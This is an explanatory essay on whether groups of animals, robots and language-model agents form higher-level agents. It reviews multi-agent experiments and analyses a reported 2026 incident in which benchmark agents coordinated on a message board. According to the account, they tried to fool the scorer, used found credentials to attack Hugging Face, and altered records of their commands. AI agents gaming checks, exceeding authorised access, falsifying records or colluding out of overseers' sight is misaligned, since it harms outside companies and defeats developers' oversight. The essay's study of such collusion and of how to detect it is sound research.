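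Groups in the model choose best when the feedback is just strong enough for these alternative outcomes to appear. With more options, the feedback must be stronger to reach that point. A group whose feedback suits four options may therefore do worse when it has only two, and adding a poor third option can change how often the group chooses the best. An observer would call such a group irrational, although no member's opinion of any option changed.

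Nicolis and colleagues attribute differences between species to the strength of feedback. Slime mould, a single-celled organism that grows tubes between sources of food, has strong feedback, and its preferences change when researchers add an option. *Temnothorax* ants have weaker feedback while scouts are recruiting, and their preferences stay stable. On this account, whether a group passes a decoy test may depend mainly on how strongly its members follow one another, so the result is poor evidence either way about whether the group represents a goal.

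### Fish in the shade and robots that build

Tracking a moving target seems to require more than a threshold. In 2013, Andrew Berdahl and colleagues reported that schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer the dark, could follow moving patches of shade around a tank. Single fish tracked the shade poorly, and larger schools did better than smaller ones.

In this explanation, no fish needs to know which way the shade lies. The fish swim faster in bright light than in the dark, and they stay close to their neighbours. When only one side of the school is in the shade, the side in the light moves ahead and the school turns towards the dark, as a cart turns when one wheel rolls more slowly than the other.

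An observer could predict the school well by assuming that it wants to be in the shade and senses where the shade is. Each fish has this goal too, so again only the capability is new. An observer could test the explanation by making the fish swim at the same speed everywhere. A school that relied on differences in speed would then lose the shade, but one that could sense the shade's direction in some other way would still find it.

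Investigators can write the rules that robots follow, rather than having to infer them as they do with animals. In 2014, Justin Werfel, Kirstin Petersen and Radhika Nagpal described a team of small robots, inspired by termites, that build structures out of blocks. A user supplies the design, and a program converts it into rules for moving and placing blocks. Each robot follows these rules using what it senses nearby, with no robot in charge. The robots influence one another through the structure, since a block that one robot places changes what the next robot finds.

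Treating the team as one agent that wants to finish the structure predicts the result well, and the goal does exist in the user's design, but the team itself may not pursue it. If someone added a block in the wrong place, a team trying to match the design would remove it or change its plan. Robots whose rules cover only adding blocks might get stuck or build something else. In that case, under Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, the agent might be the team together with the user and the program, because a change in what the user wanted would lead to different rules.

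Researchers could also use robots like these to test the methods. An investigator who knows the robots' rules can work out how the team will respond to a missing robot, a misplaced block or a new design. The investigator can then give another observer only the trajectories and check which of these responses the observer's single-agent model predicts correctly.

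## Controlled experiments with groups of AI agents

Language models are harder to analyse than Werfel's robots because nobody writes the rules for how the models respond to one another. But an experimenter can run the same kind of group hundreds of times with different instructions.

### Ten agents guess a number

Christoph Riedl took this approach in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. In his experiment, ten agents try to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, then learns only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents can't talk, see one another's guesses or find out how many others there are.

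Agents that all reason the same way do badly at this task. Suppose the hidden number is 117. If all ten agents guess 12, their total of 120 is too high. If they all then guess 11, their total of 110 is too low, and they may go back and forth indefinitely. To succeed, they have to guess different numbers, for example with seven guessing 12 and three guessing 11.

Riedl used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and ran 200 groups with each of three prompts:

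- The **control** prompt explained the game and told agents to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range.
- The **persona** prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- The **persona and others** prompt also told agents to think about what the others might guess, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

He applied three main tests. The first uses the criterion Ψ, with the error in the group's total as the group variable. The second tests for synergy between pairs of agents, meaning information about the pair's next guesses that neither agent provides alone. The third measures how much three agents' guesses together reveal about the group's next error.

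Short games can produce high scores by chance, so Riedl compared each score with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents within a round, which removes any lasting roles. Another rearranged the rounds in blocks, which disrupts how the agents' guesses fit together over time. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

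| Test | Control | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ is higher than in shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Share of groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The last row is the best evidence for Riedl's conclusion that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. The agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they were also told to think about the others. One agent, for example, chose 8 to cover the low end in case another picked 9 or 10. But the behaviour of three agents together predicted the group's error no better than that of the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to each agent responding to the group's overall result rather than to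 particular partners.

The other two rows point the opposite way, since the evidence for synergy is weakest with the prompt that supposedly integrates the group. The effect is also small. After Riedl removed trends over time, the median Ψ was about 0.07 bits above the shuffled data, while the group's error, recorded only as high or low, contains about 1 bit. Only 3.5% of individual groups passed the Ψ test at the 5% level, which is fewer than expected by chance. A test that combines all the groups can still be highly significant if many of them lean slightly towards synergy, but an investigator couldn't tell which groups have it.

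The results for pairs depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and removed time trends, he found synergy with the first two prompts but not the third. When he instead compared the groups with simulated agents that always guess the middle of the range, he found synergy only with the third prompt.

The measure for pairs is also flawed because it can show synergy between agents that never affect each other. Suppose two such agents each repeat their last choice, high or low, with a probability of 0.9. Each agent's last choice gives 0.53 bits of information about its own next choice, so the two together give 1.06 bits about the pair. Both definitions of redundancy that Riedl uses would count 0.53 bits as redundant, because each agent provides that amount, even though the two amounts are about different agents. The remaining 0.53 bits would count as synergy.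 Shuffling the rounds disrupts each agent's habits as well as any link between agents, so it can't rule out habit as the source of the synergy.

### Coordinated roles or a higher-level agent?

Riedl's experiment is better evidence of coordinated roles than of a higher-level agent. He gave every agent the group's goal in its prompt, so the goal isn't emergent. In the third prompt, he also asked the agents to complement one another. They partly did so without communicating, which is impressive, but they were following an instruction.

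The groups also don't behave like one competent player. Someone who chose all ten guesses in each round could treat the total as a single number from 0 to 500 and find it in at most nine rounds by halving the range. About 77% of Riedl's groups were still playing in round ten. A model of a less efficient player might predict the groups better, but Riedl didn't test one.

Coordination didn't clearly help the groups succeed either. GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Riedl estimates that the third prompt raised it by about 3 percentage points by increasing synergy, but this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). He repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt:

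| Model | Success with control | Success with persona | Success with persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped all four models, but adding the instruction to think about others then lowered success in three of them. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly swung between guessing too high and too low. Qwen3 often got stuck in its reasoning because it didn't conclude that the others had changed their guesses, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Riedl added a line telling Qwen3 to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering, so its results aren't strictly comparable with those of the other models.

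### Preferences that appear only in a group

Riedl gave his agents a common goal, but other experiments test whether groups develop preferences that nobody specified. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied populations of 24 agents that met in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter from a list, and gained 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and lost 50 otherwise. Agents remembered their last five meetings, but weren't told in the prompt that they belonged to a population.

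All four models tested developed conventions, with all agents in a group eventually choosing the same letter. When agents chose from ten letters, three of the models reached agreement within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. These results show that a group can coordinate without a planner or a common goal, since each agent only tries to match whichever agent it meets.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference. For example, Llama 3.1 70B agents with no memory chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. By their third meeting, they chose M 56.3% of the time, and M's advantage grew as they met others who had already settled on it.

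This results from how agents respond to failure. Suppose an agent chooses M while its partner chooses Q, and then chooses Q while its next partner chooses M. In the third meeting, it chooses M 84.8% of the time. After the same history with M and Q swapped, an agent should choose Q equally often, but does so only 45.1% of the time.

The members have a bias, but it appears only when they have something to remember. An investigator could find it by giving a single agent an invented history. So the claim that a group has a disposition its members lack when tested alone depends heavily on which tests the investigator tried.

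Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the letter the population had not settled on. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to overturn a convention. Llama 3.1 70B populations that started on Q switched to M without any such agents. This is a little like List and Pettit's robot putting a fallen cylinder upright, but it is also like a ball rolling back to the bottom of a bowl, which takes no agency. Agreeing on M also earns nobody more points than agreeing on Q, so the switch serves no purpose in the game.

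*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can amplify individual biases, create new ones or override the model's own preferences. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models, so a test on five agents may be a poor guide to how fifty would behave.

### Groups that get stuck

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues worked out when a group will hold an opinion its members would otherwise reject. In most of their experiments, 50 copies of a model each support one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of what the others support and says which it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier steps.

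Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula described almost all the responses:

P(agent supports A) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the others are evenly split, an agent supports A 60% of the time. If 90% of them support B, it supports A only 6% of the time. This is less than the 10% who already support A, so support for A shrinks further, and the group settles with more than 96% supporting B. With a stronger bias of h = 0.3, an agent facing the same 90% majority supports A 12% of the time, so support for A grows and the group eventually returns to A.

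With Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, over 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where groups could get stuck, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a small version of GPT-5. When De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured, the formula correctly distinguished the pairs where groups kept that opinion from those where they switched to the favoured one.

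The term "misaligned" for the stuck groups means only that a group supports the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The pairs included cats and dogs as well as political questions. The agents only stated opinions, so the experiment doesn't show that a group would act on them.

A group can keep an opinion after the cause of that opinion is gone. In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that always supported the disfavoured opinion to a group of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the 35 were removed. The group in effect has a memory that no single agent has, because the current list of opinions preserves the information. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this is an emergent capability.

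The formula for one agent already explains why the group stays where it is, so the group's staying there isn't evidence of an emergent goal. Two groups with the same members and instructions can also end up on opposite sides because of their histories. As with the letters, testing one agent is enough to reveal the tendency. De Marzo and colleagues point out that showing a single model an invented list of opinions could make it take a position it would otherwise reject.

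### Finding coalitions inside neural networks

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) examines agents' *hidden states* (the values that a neural network computes between its input and its output) rather than what the agents say or do. It defines a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states share more information with one another than with those of agents outside the set.

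The method has four steps:

1. Record every agent's hidden states over many episodes.
2. Estimate the mutual information between the hidden states of each pair of agents.
3. Divide the agents into two sets, A and B, so that little of this information crosses the boundary.
4. If the division is clear enough, repeat the process within each set.

For step 3, the cost of a division is:

cost = (information crossing) / (total for A) + (information crossing) / (total for B)

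A set's total is the sum of what each of its members shares with all the other agents. Dividing by the totals stops the method from simply splitting off one weakly connected agent.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 share 0.5 bits, agents 3 and 4 share 0.5 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1 bits. Separating 1 and 2 from 3 and 4 gives a score of 0.4/1.4 + 0.4/1.4, or about 0.57. Separating 1 and 3 from 2 and 4 gives about 1.71, and splitting off agent 1 gives about 1.33, so the method chooses the first division, which has the lowest score.

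Forty agents can be divided into two sets in about 550 billion ways, too many to check. The method finds an approximate answer using an eigenvector, a list of numbers calculated from the table of mutual information, which is why it is called *spectral*. Each agent gets one number, and the sign of that number shows which set the agent belongs to. In the example, agents 1 and 2 get one sign and agents 3 and 4 the other. This avoids much of the search through possible groups. However, the method considers only information shared between pairs, so it would miss the synergy of the two switches and the alarm.

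Berg and colleagues first trained twelve simple agents in three groups of four, each containing two pairs. Agents earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group and their partner. In four of five training runs, the method's first division kept every group whole, and in the fifth it misplaced one agent. It found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, the method correctly identified the new groups in all five runs, even though rewards soon returned to normal.

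This is one of their reasons for saying that behaviour alone is often insufficient. Agents can reorganise internally while their performance looks the same. They can also behave alike without being connected, because they have the same training data, prompts or rewards.

An experiment with twelve agents that learned separately demonstrated the second problem. Each of three groups had its own fixed rule to imitate, and members of the same group ended up agreeing 98.4% of the time. Two standard methods that sorted the agents by behaviour found three perfect coalitions. When every agent received different random inputs, the spectral method found no meaningful boundary, and mutual information was almost the same within its sets as between them (a ratio of 1.01).

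But when the agents in this second experiment received the same inputs, the false groups reappeared in their hidden states. That casts doubt on the first experiment, where the members of each group all received the same signal, which varied from episode to episode. Each agent's only other inputs were a similar signal for its pair and its own fixed identity. The trained networks did not observe one another, so only the shared signals could link their hidden states. The method correctly found which agents were reading the same signal. Two robots reading the same beacon would also share a signal, so this result doesn't establish that the agents form a higher-level agent.

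The language model test is even further from a test on a real group. Berg and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, descriptions of four people and treated the hidden states at the four names as if they were agents. When the text described two teams, the method identified them in all five sets of prompts. When the stated teams conflicted with who was working with whom, the method grouped people by their stated teams. This shows how one model represents a story about teams. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show coalitions among interacting models, and they recommend the method for screening rather than as proof of collusion.

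Their view that behaviour is insufficient seems to conflict with Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, which relies on a group's behaviour. The conflict mostly disappears if behaviour includes responses to interventions. An investigator could change the input to one of the separately trained agents and see that the others behave as before. A coalition that didn't affect behaviour under any intervention wouldn't be a higher-level agent by that definition.

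An intervention requires control over what agents see or do, but it works even if the investigator can use the models only by sending them text. Berg and colleagues' method requires the models' hidden states, so the investigator needs the weights or the developer's help. It also requires many recordings (150 episodes or 200 prompts in these experiments) and a way to give each agent different inputs.

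### Leaders among trained agents

Mutual information has no direction, so it can't show who is following whom. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, measured the direction of influence in a simulation where three agents learned to push a box to a target past obstacles. They calculated how much each agent's action would change if another agent's state changed slightly. The larger the change, the more the first agent depends on the second. Adding up these dependencies shows which agents have the most influence.

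The agents formed a hierarchy that nobody had programmed. Influence shifted between them as the task changed from pushing a box in a straight line to turning it or avoiding an obstacle, and agents in useful positions tended to lead. The random values in the networks before training also affected the hierarchy. Some teams had one leader throughout, while in others the lead alternated between agents.

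With the two robots, this calculation could distinguish a leader from a beacon. But it requires access to the rules that turn each agent's observations into actions. It also describes a team's organisation but not its goals. Chen and colleagues trained all three agents for the same objective, so moving the box to the target wasn't an emergent goal.

### Copies of one model

Copies of a language model have the same weights and often nearly the same prompt, whereas people who reach the same decision have usually had different experiences. Agreement among copies is therefore weak evidence of a common plan, even when the same agreement would be striking among independent agents. Suppose ten agents each choose between suppliers X and Y. If each tosses a coin, the probability that all ten choose X is about 0.1%. If they are copies of a model that chooses X 95% of the time, the probability is about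 60%, even if they have never been in contact.

De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated this kind of bias from influence between agents. He arranged copies of a model on a grid and repeatedly asked them to answer yes or no after seeing their four neighbours' answers. From the record of answers, he estimated two numbers in this formula:

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = 2(h + Jk)

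Here k is the number of neighbours saying yes minus the number saying no, h is the model's bias, and J is the influence of each neighbour.

In all three small models De Nobili tested, bias (h) was much stronger than influence (J). For Llama 3.1 8B at the least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. With those values, an agent with evenly split neighbours would say yes 99.6% of the time, and one whose neighbours all said no would still say yes 94% of the time. De Nobili concludes that when bias dominates like this, agreement among many copies is no better evidence than repeated answers from one copy.

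This seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues, who found strong conformity in many cases. But they asked about meaningful opinions and showed each agent the whole group, while De Nobili asked a question with almost no content and showed each agent only four neighbours. An investigator would need to measure bias and influence again for each model, prompt and task.

Copies of the same agent find it harder to act differently than to act alike. If two copies with the same prompt each have to choose a site, they may keep choosing the same one. Complementary behaviour is therefore better evidence of coordination than agreement is, although it can also result from different personas or a little randomness.

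Agents that share weights could still form a higher-level agent. They might coordinate because each copy can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself. The investigator has to show that the group responds as a unit in ways that similar but separate copies would not.

### Separating similarity from a group goal

The simplest control is to run the copies separately, with the same prompts and no contact. If ten separate copies all choose supplier X as often as the group does, contact adds nothing. A second control is to swap the suppliers' names. De Nobili similarly reversed what "yes" and "no" stood for, and in two of his three models the groups' choices mostly followed the word rather than its meaning.

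An investigator can also change the bias directly. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) raises or lowers the probability that each agent produces a particular answer, then measures how far the group agrees on it. Groups became sharply aligned when there was little randomness and the bias was strong enough. Investigators can use measurements like these to estimate how much agreement to expect from individual bias before they suggest that the group has a goal.

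Mixing models is a stronger control. If coordination depends on identical weights, it should weaken when half the agents come from another developer. But it could also weaken because the models have incompatible habits, like the two that Hammond and colleagues trained on different driving conventions, so weaker coordination is hard to interpret. Coordination that persists is more informative, though different models may have learned similar biases from similar data. The experiments by Riedl, by Ashery and colleagues, by De Marzo and colleagues, and by De Nobili all used copies of one model within each group.

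Replacing members tests whether the pattern depends on particular agents. An investigator could replace one agent at a time with a fresh copy that has no memory, until none of the originals remained. If the group kept pursuing the same result, the goal might be held in its messages, shared files or division of roles. But De Marzo and colleagues' groups would also pass this test, because any newcomer who sees the list of opinions will probably join the majority. The investigator would also have to change the circumstances and see whether the group finds a new way to reach the same result.

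The most direct control is to change what the group gains without changing any member's own payoff. Suppose each of the ten agents buys parts for one factory and has to minimise that factory's costs. Supplier X charges $100 per factory and supplier Y charges $105. Y then offers the parent company a $100 rebate if all ten factories buy from it, but the rebate doesn't appear in any factory's accounts. Agents that care only about their own factories will stay with X, while a group that pursues the company's profit will switch to Y together, since the rebate is more than the $50 in extra costs.

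The investigator has to tell the agents about the offer, and should also give the same information to a single copy that controls all ten factories. If that copy chooses Y, the model may already have the company's profit as a goal, in which case the goal isn't emergent. Ten copies might also switch without discussing it, each expecting the others to reason as it does. Repeating the test with a mixture of models would show whether the switch depends on the agents being copies of the same model.

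## Evidence from deployed AI systems

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that they knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those built on language models. Emergent agency was the only topic in their report without a case study, and their closest example was Werfel's team of construction robots. Seventeen months later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

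The agents attacked a real company during a test, not while working for customers. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's.

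### From separate tests to a joint project

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in this way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task found somewhere to leave messages for the others and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

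They soon began looking for a way to cheat that would work for all of them. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the hidden strings without using the specified flaws. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would fail any agent whose records showed cheating. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

According to METR, OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. An observer who knew this and assumed the agents did too would have predicted that they would submit the strings and stop. To predict what the agents actually did, the observer would have had to infer their mistaken belief about the check as well as their goal, as with the robot that thinks the shelf is on the left.

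### How the agents divided the work

On July 9, the agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active.

Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to the main coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. Other agents ran their own projects, so the group had several leaders rather than one planner.

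The agents also developed rules for working together. They could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It announced a countdown, waited for objections, then restored the file. The owner later thanked it.

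These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that someone had changed its files even though it had asked everyone to wait. Agents controlled by a single planner wouldn't need to ask each other for permission or argue over files. But people in companies also miss messages and overwrite each other's work, and it is often still useful to model a company as one agent.

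### How the attack spread

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would reveal how the scorer worked. On July 10, one of them found working credentials for the site and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers.

Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. The higher figure is for 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. By the afternoon, about 60% of messages were about the attack. Agents had specialised in different parts of it, and several coordinators were assigning the work.

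This looks like a group changing its plan, but as with the two robots, a planner, a leader or a shared signal could produce the same change. METR had more evidence than a list of joint actions. It could often tell which agent had written a message and which had read it, and it had the agents' *chains of thought*, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

METR used an AI model to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

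| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have read the news on the board and decided for themselves to join, which looks more like separate agents responding to a shared signal than a planner sending orders. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, so it isn't surprising that so many made the same decision.

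The agents may also have been copying each other, as in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but continued partly because its "peers" were "doing it". This is only one remark, so we can't tell from it how common this was.

METR concluded that the main motive was to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. The AI classifier chose understanding the scorer as the primary motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or records of other attempts for about 30%. But METR says these two motives were often hard to separate, and it didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. The counts in the table add up to 367, almost four reasons per agent, so it is hard to know which reasons were decisive.

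### Agents that risked their own tasks

The best evidence that agents were working for the group comes from experiments that could ruin an agent's own test but give the others useful information. For example, some agents left scripts that would report on the scorer after submission, when the agents themselves would have stopped running and couldn't use the results.

The main coordinator also appointed recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little of their budget left. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that its own test was already lost and that the results would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent appears to have gone ahead.

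A group goal would explain such choices, but so would a little concern for others. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing its test, and an experiment would end that chance but give each of 300 other agents an extra 0.1% chance of passing. On average, the group would lose 0.02 passes and gain 0.3. An agent that cared only about its own test would refuse to run the experiment. A planner that wanted as many passes as possible would run it, but so would an agent that cared one-tenth as much about each other agent's test as about its own. That agent would value the others' gain at 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 it would lose.

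To distinguish the planner from an agent with a little concern for others, an observer needs cases in which the volunteer has more to lose. If the volunteer's own chance of passing were 10%, the planner would still accept the experiment, but the other agent would refuse.

METR describes one case that suggests an agent had limited concern for the others. The agent that first proposed the reporting scripts prepared a more ambitious one for its own submission, but deleted it minutes before submitting. In its reasoning, it weighed the risk to its own test against the small chance that the script would help it pass. A planner acting for the whole group would also have counted the value of the information to the other agents.

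In another case, an agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run for an experiment after others pressed it to. This may not have been a much bigger sacrifice, because the agent had decided that its own chance of success might already be close to zero. In these examples, the agents look more like individuals who gave some weight to one another's success than like parts of a single planner.

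Pure self-interest doesn't explain their behaviour either. Selfish agents would have let others make the sacrifices the experiments required and then used the results, but METR saw no such free-riding. Some volunteers may simply have been obeying. One reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A researcher noted that the agents' training had included collaboration with other agents in some cases, but METR didn't investigate whether this caused their behaviour.

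### Whose goal was it?

Neither METR nor OpenAI claims that the group had a goal of its own. METR describes agents with impossible tasks as having a common objective, and usually puts "collective" in quotation marks. The seven questions it agreed to answer included whether copies of the models had collaborated significantly, but not whether they had formed an agent.

OpenAI's technical report says the agents were pursuing their goal of solving the evaluation tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks. Both descriptions concern what the individual agents were trying to do.

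The case for an emergent capability is stronger. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments required at least two agents, because an agent that submitted its work couldn't stay to learn from the result. METR says it didn't run experiments to test how hard the other milestones were. The group didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

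Part of what Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 is therefore out of date, because there is now a well-documented case in which advanced AI agents did serious harm through capabilities that they probably lacked individually. The group may also have been a higher-level agent, in the sense that its behaviour could be predicted by treating it as one. An observer who assumed on July 10 that the agents on the board wanted to fool the scorer could have expected them to follow up any promising source of information about the scorer. But nobody has tested whether this assumption would have predicted their behaviour better than a model of separate agents that shared information.

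An emergent goal is harder to find. The best candidate is the wish to strengthen the group, for example by collecting credentials and tools that might be useful later. Hammond and colleagues had suggested that groups of agents might seek power because it would help the group, even if it wouldn't help individual members. Fooling the scorer is a weaker candidate, because it was a way for agents to pass their own tests, which they already wanted to do before they found the board.

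Yet individual agents expressed this wish in their own reasoning. The wish may be like the preference for the letter M in Ashery and colleagues' experiments, which was already in the model but appeared only when agents interacted. An investigator could test this by showing a single copy of the model an invented message board. METR couldn't run this test on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

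### Interruptions that nobody planned as experiments

Several events changed the group's circumstances, much as an experimenter might have. On July 6, two days before the main board appeared, OpenAI replaced the system where earlier agents had been leaving messages, which erased everything they had written there. After testing resumed on July 7, agents created one board and then, about five hours later, the main one. The founder of the main board didn't know about the first one.

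The practice therefore didn't depend on the old messages and may have come from training. OpenAI traces the first such message to May 12, when an agent in a training run asked others for a file it couldn't reach. The internal model was trained while a board of this kind was in use. Alternatively, agents with similar training and the same problem might think of the same solution without learning it from a board.

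At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't establish. They included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. This doesn't show whether the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary members stopped at the same time.

On July 13, Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out, and much of the group's effort returned to OpenAI's own systems. An observer would expect an agent with a goal to adapt when a route is blocked, but each of these agents might have done the same alone. METR also doesn't know what the agents wanted from the access they gained that day.

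Some of the group's practices outlasted its members. On July 13, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Later agents found the board and adopted the practice. A group can preserve a useful convention this way without preserving a goal.

### What the records leave out

METR had unusually good records, with about 1.2 million entries from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents. To check how complete the records were, it picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. For 93 of them, it found the exact action that produced the message, and for another six it found a likely author. It estimates that the transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, because some have gaps or end early.

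The order of events was less certain, because the transcripts didn't record when each action took place. METR estimated the times from occasions when an agent happened to see a clock. When it tested the method on known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, which could make an agent that followed others appear to have led them.

Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command, or had altered the command's output. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out more extensive changes, since successful ones might leave no trace.

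The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR warns that the analysts may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Agents on the board often wrote as if they belonged to an organisation with teams, owners and deadlines, and a credulous reader could mistake this language for evidence that the organisation existed.

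Chains of thought are more informative than messages, but they may not show what caused an action. An agent might write that it was joining to help its peers when it would have joined anyway. To test this, an investigator would have to run the same agents without the board, or with a board that reported no success against Hugging Face. The incident happened once and had no such control group.

Outsiders seldom have even these records. Hammond and colleagues point out that measuring emergent behaviour may require information about deployed agents that third parties and other developers can't get. Developers who have the information may still overlook its importance. On June 27, OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to agents that were using an improvised message board, but according to OpenAI, the significance of the messages wasn't apparent to the leaders in charge of incident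 response.

The Decoder reported that METR also wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. This could help establish whether the agents learned to serve a group during training or began to do so only after they met.

### Many accounts, one operator

Researchers who study social networks can see what accounts post and when, but usually not the reasoning or private messages behind the posts. They often want to know whether one operator runs many of the accounts. In 2021, Diogo Pacheco and colleagues described a general method for finding coordinated accounts and applied it to Twitter.

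The researchers first choose a type of action that unrelated accounts are unlikely to share, such as posting the same images or using the same hashtags in the same order. They list each account's actions of that type, then link accounts according to how many they have in common. After removing weak links, they look for clusters among the accounts that remain.

Suppose two accounts each repost ten items and have eight in common. A common measure of similarity divides the number of shared items by the square root of 10 × 10, which gives 0.8. This could be misleading if the eight items were popular, so researchers often give rare items more weight. Among 10,000 accounts, an item reposted by 5,000 might get a weight of ln(10,000/5,000), or about 0.7, while an item reposted by only five would get ln(10,000/5), or about 7.6.

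Comparing many pairs of accounts produces chance matches, as does testing many possible groups. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a million exceeded the threshold, there would be about 50 false links. The actual error rate is usually hard to measure because outsiders rarely know who runs an account.

Even a correct match shows only that the accounts are coordinated. They might belong to one operator, or to volunteers who agreed to post the same material. If one operator runs them, that operator may be the agent and the accounts its tools, as with the planner and its two robots.

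AI-run accounts could make both false positives and false negatives more common. Two people who have never met may use the same model, so their accounts may choose similar words and topics. A single operator can also tell each copy to write in a different style and post at different times. The accounts would then share few visible traces even though one person gave them all the same goal.

Both problems arise on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in 2026. Two agents that post the same complaint there might share an operator or a model, or one might have read the other's post. If an observer could hide the first post from the second agent, and that agent still posted the complaint, this would rule out copying but not a shared operator or model.
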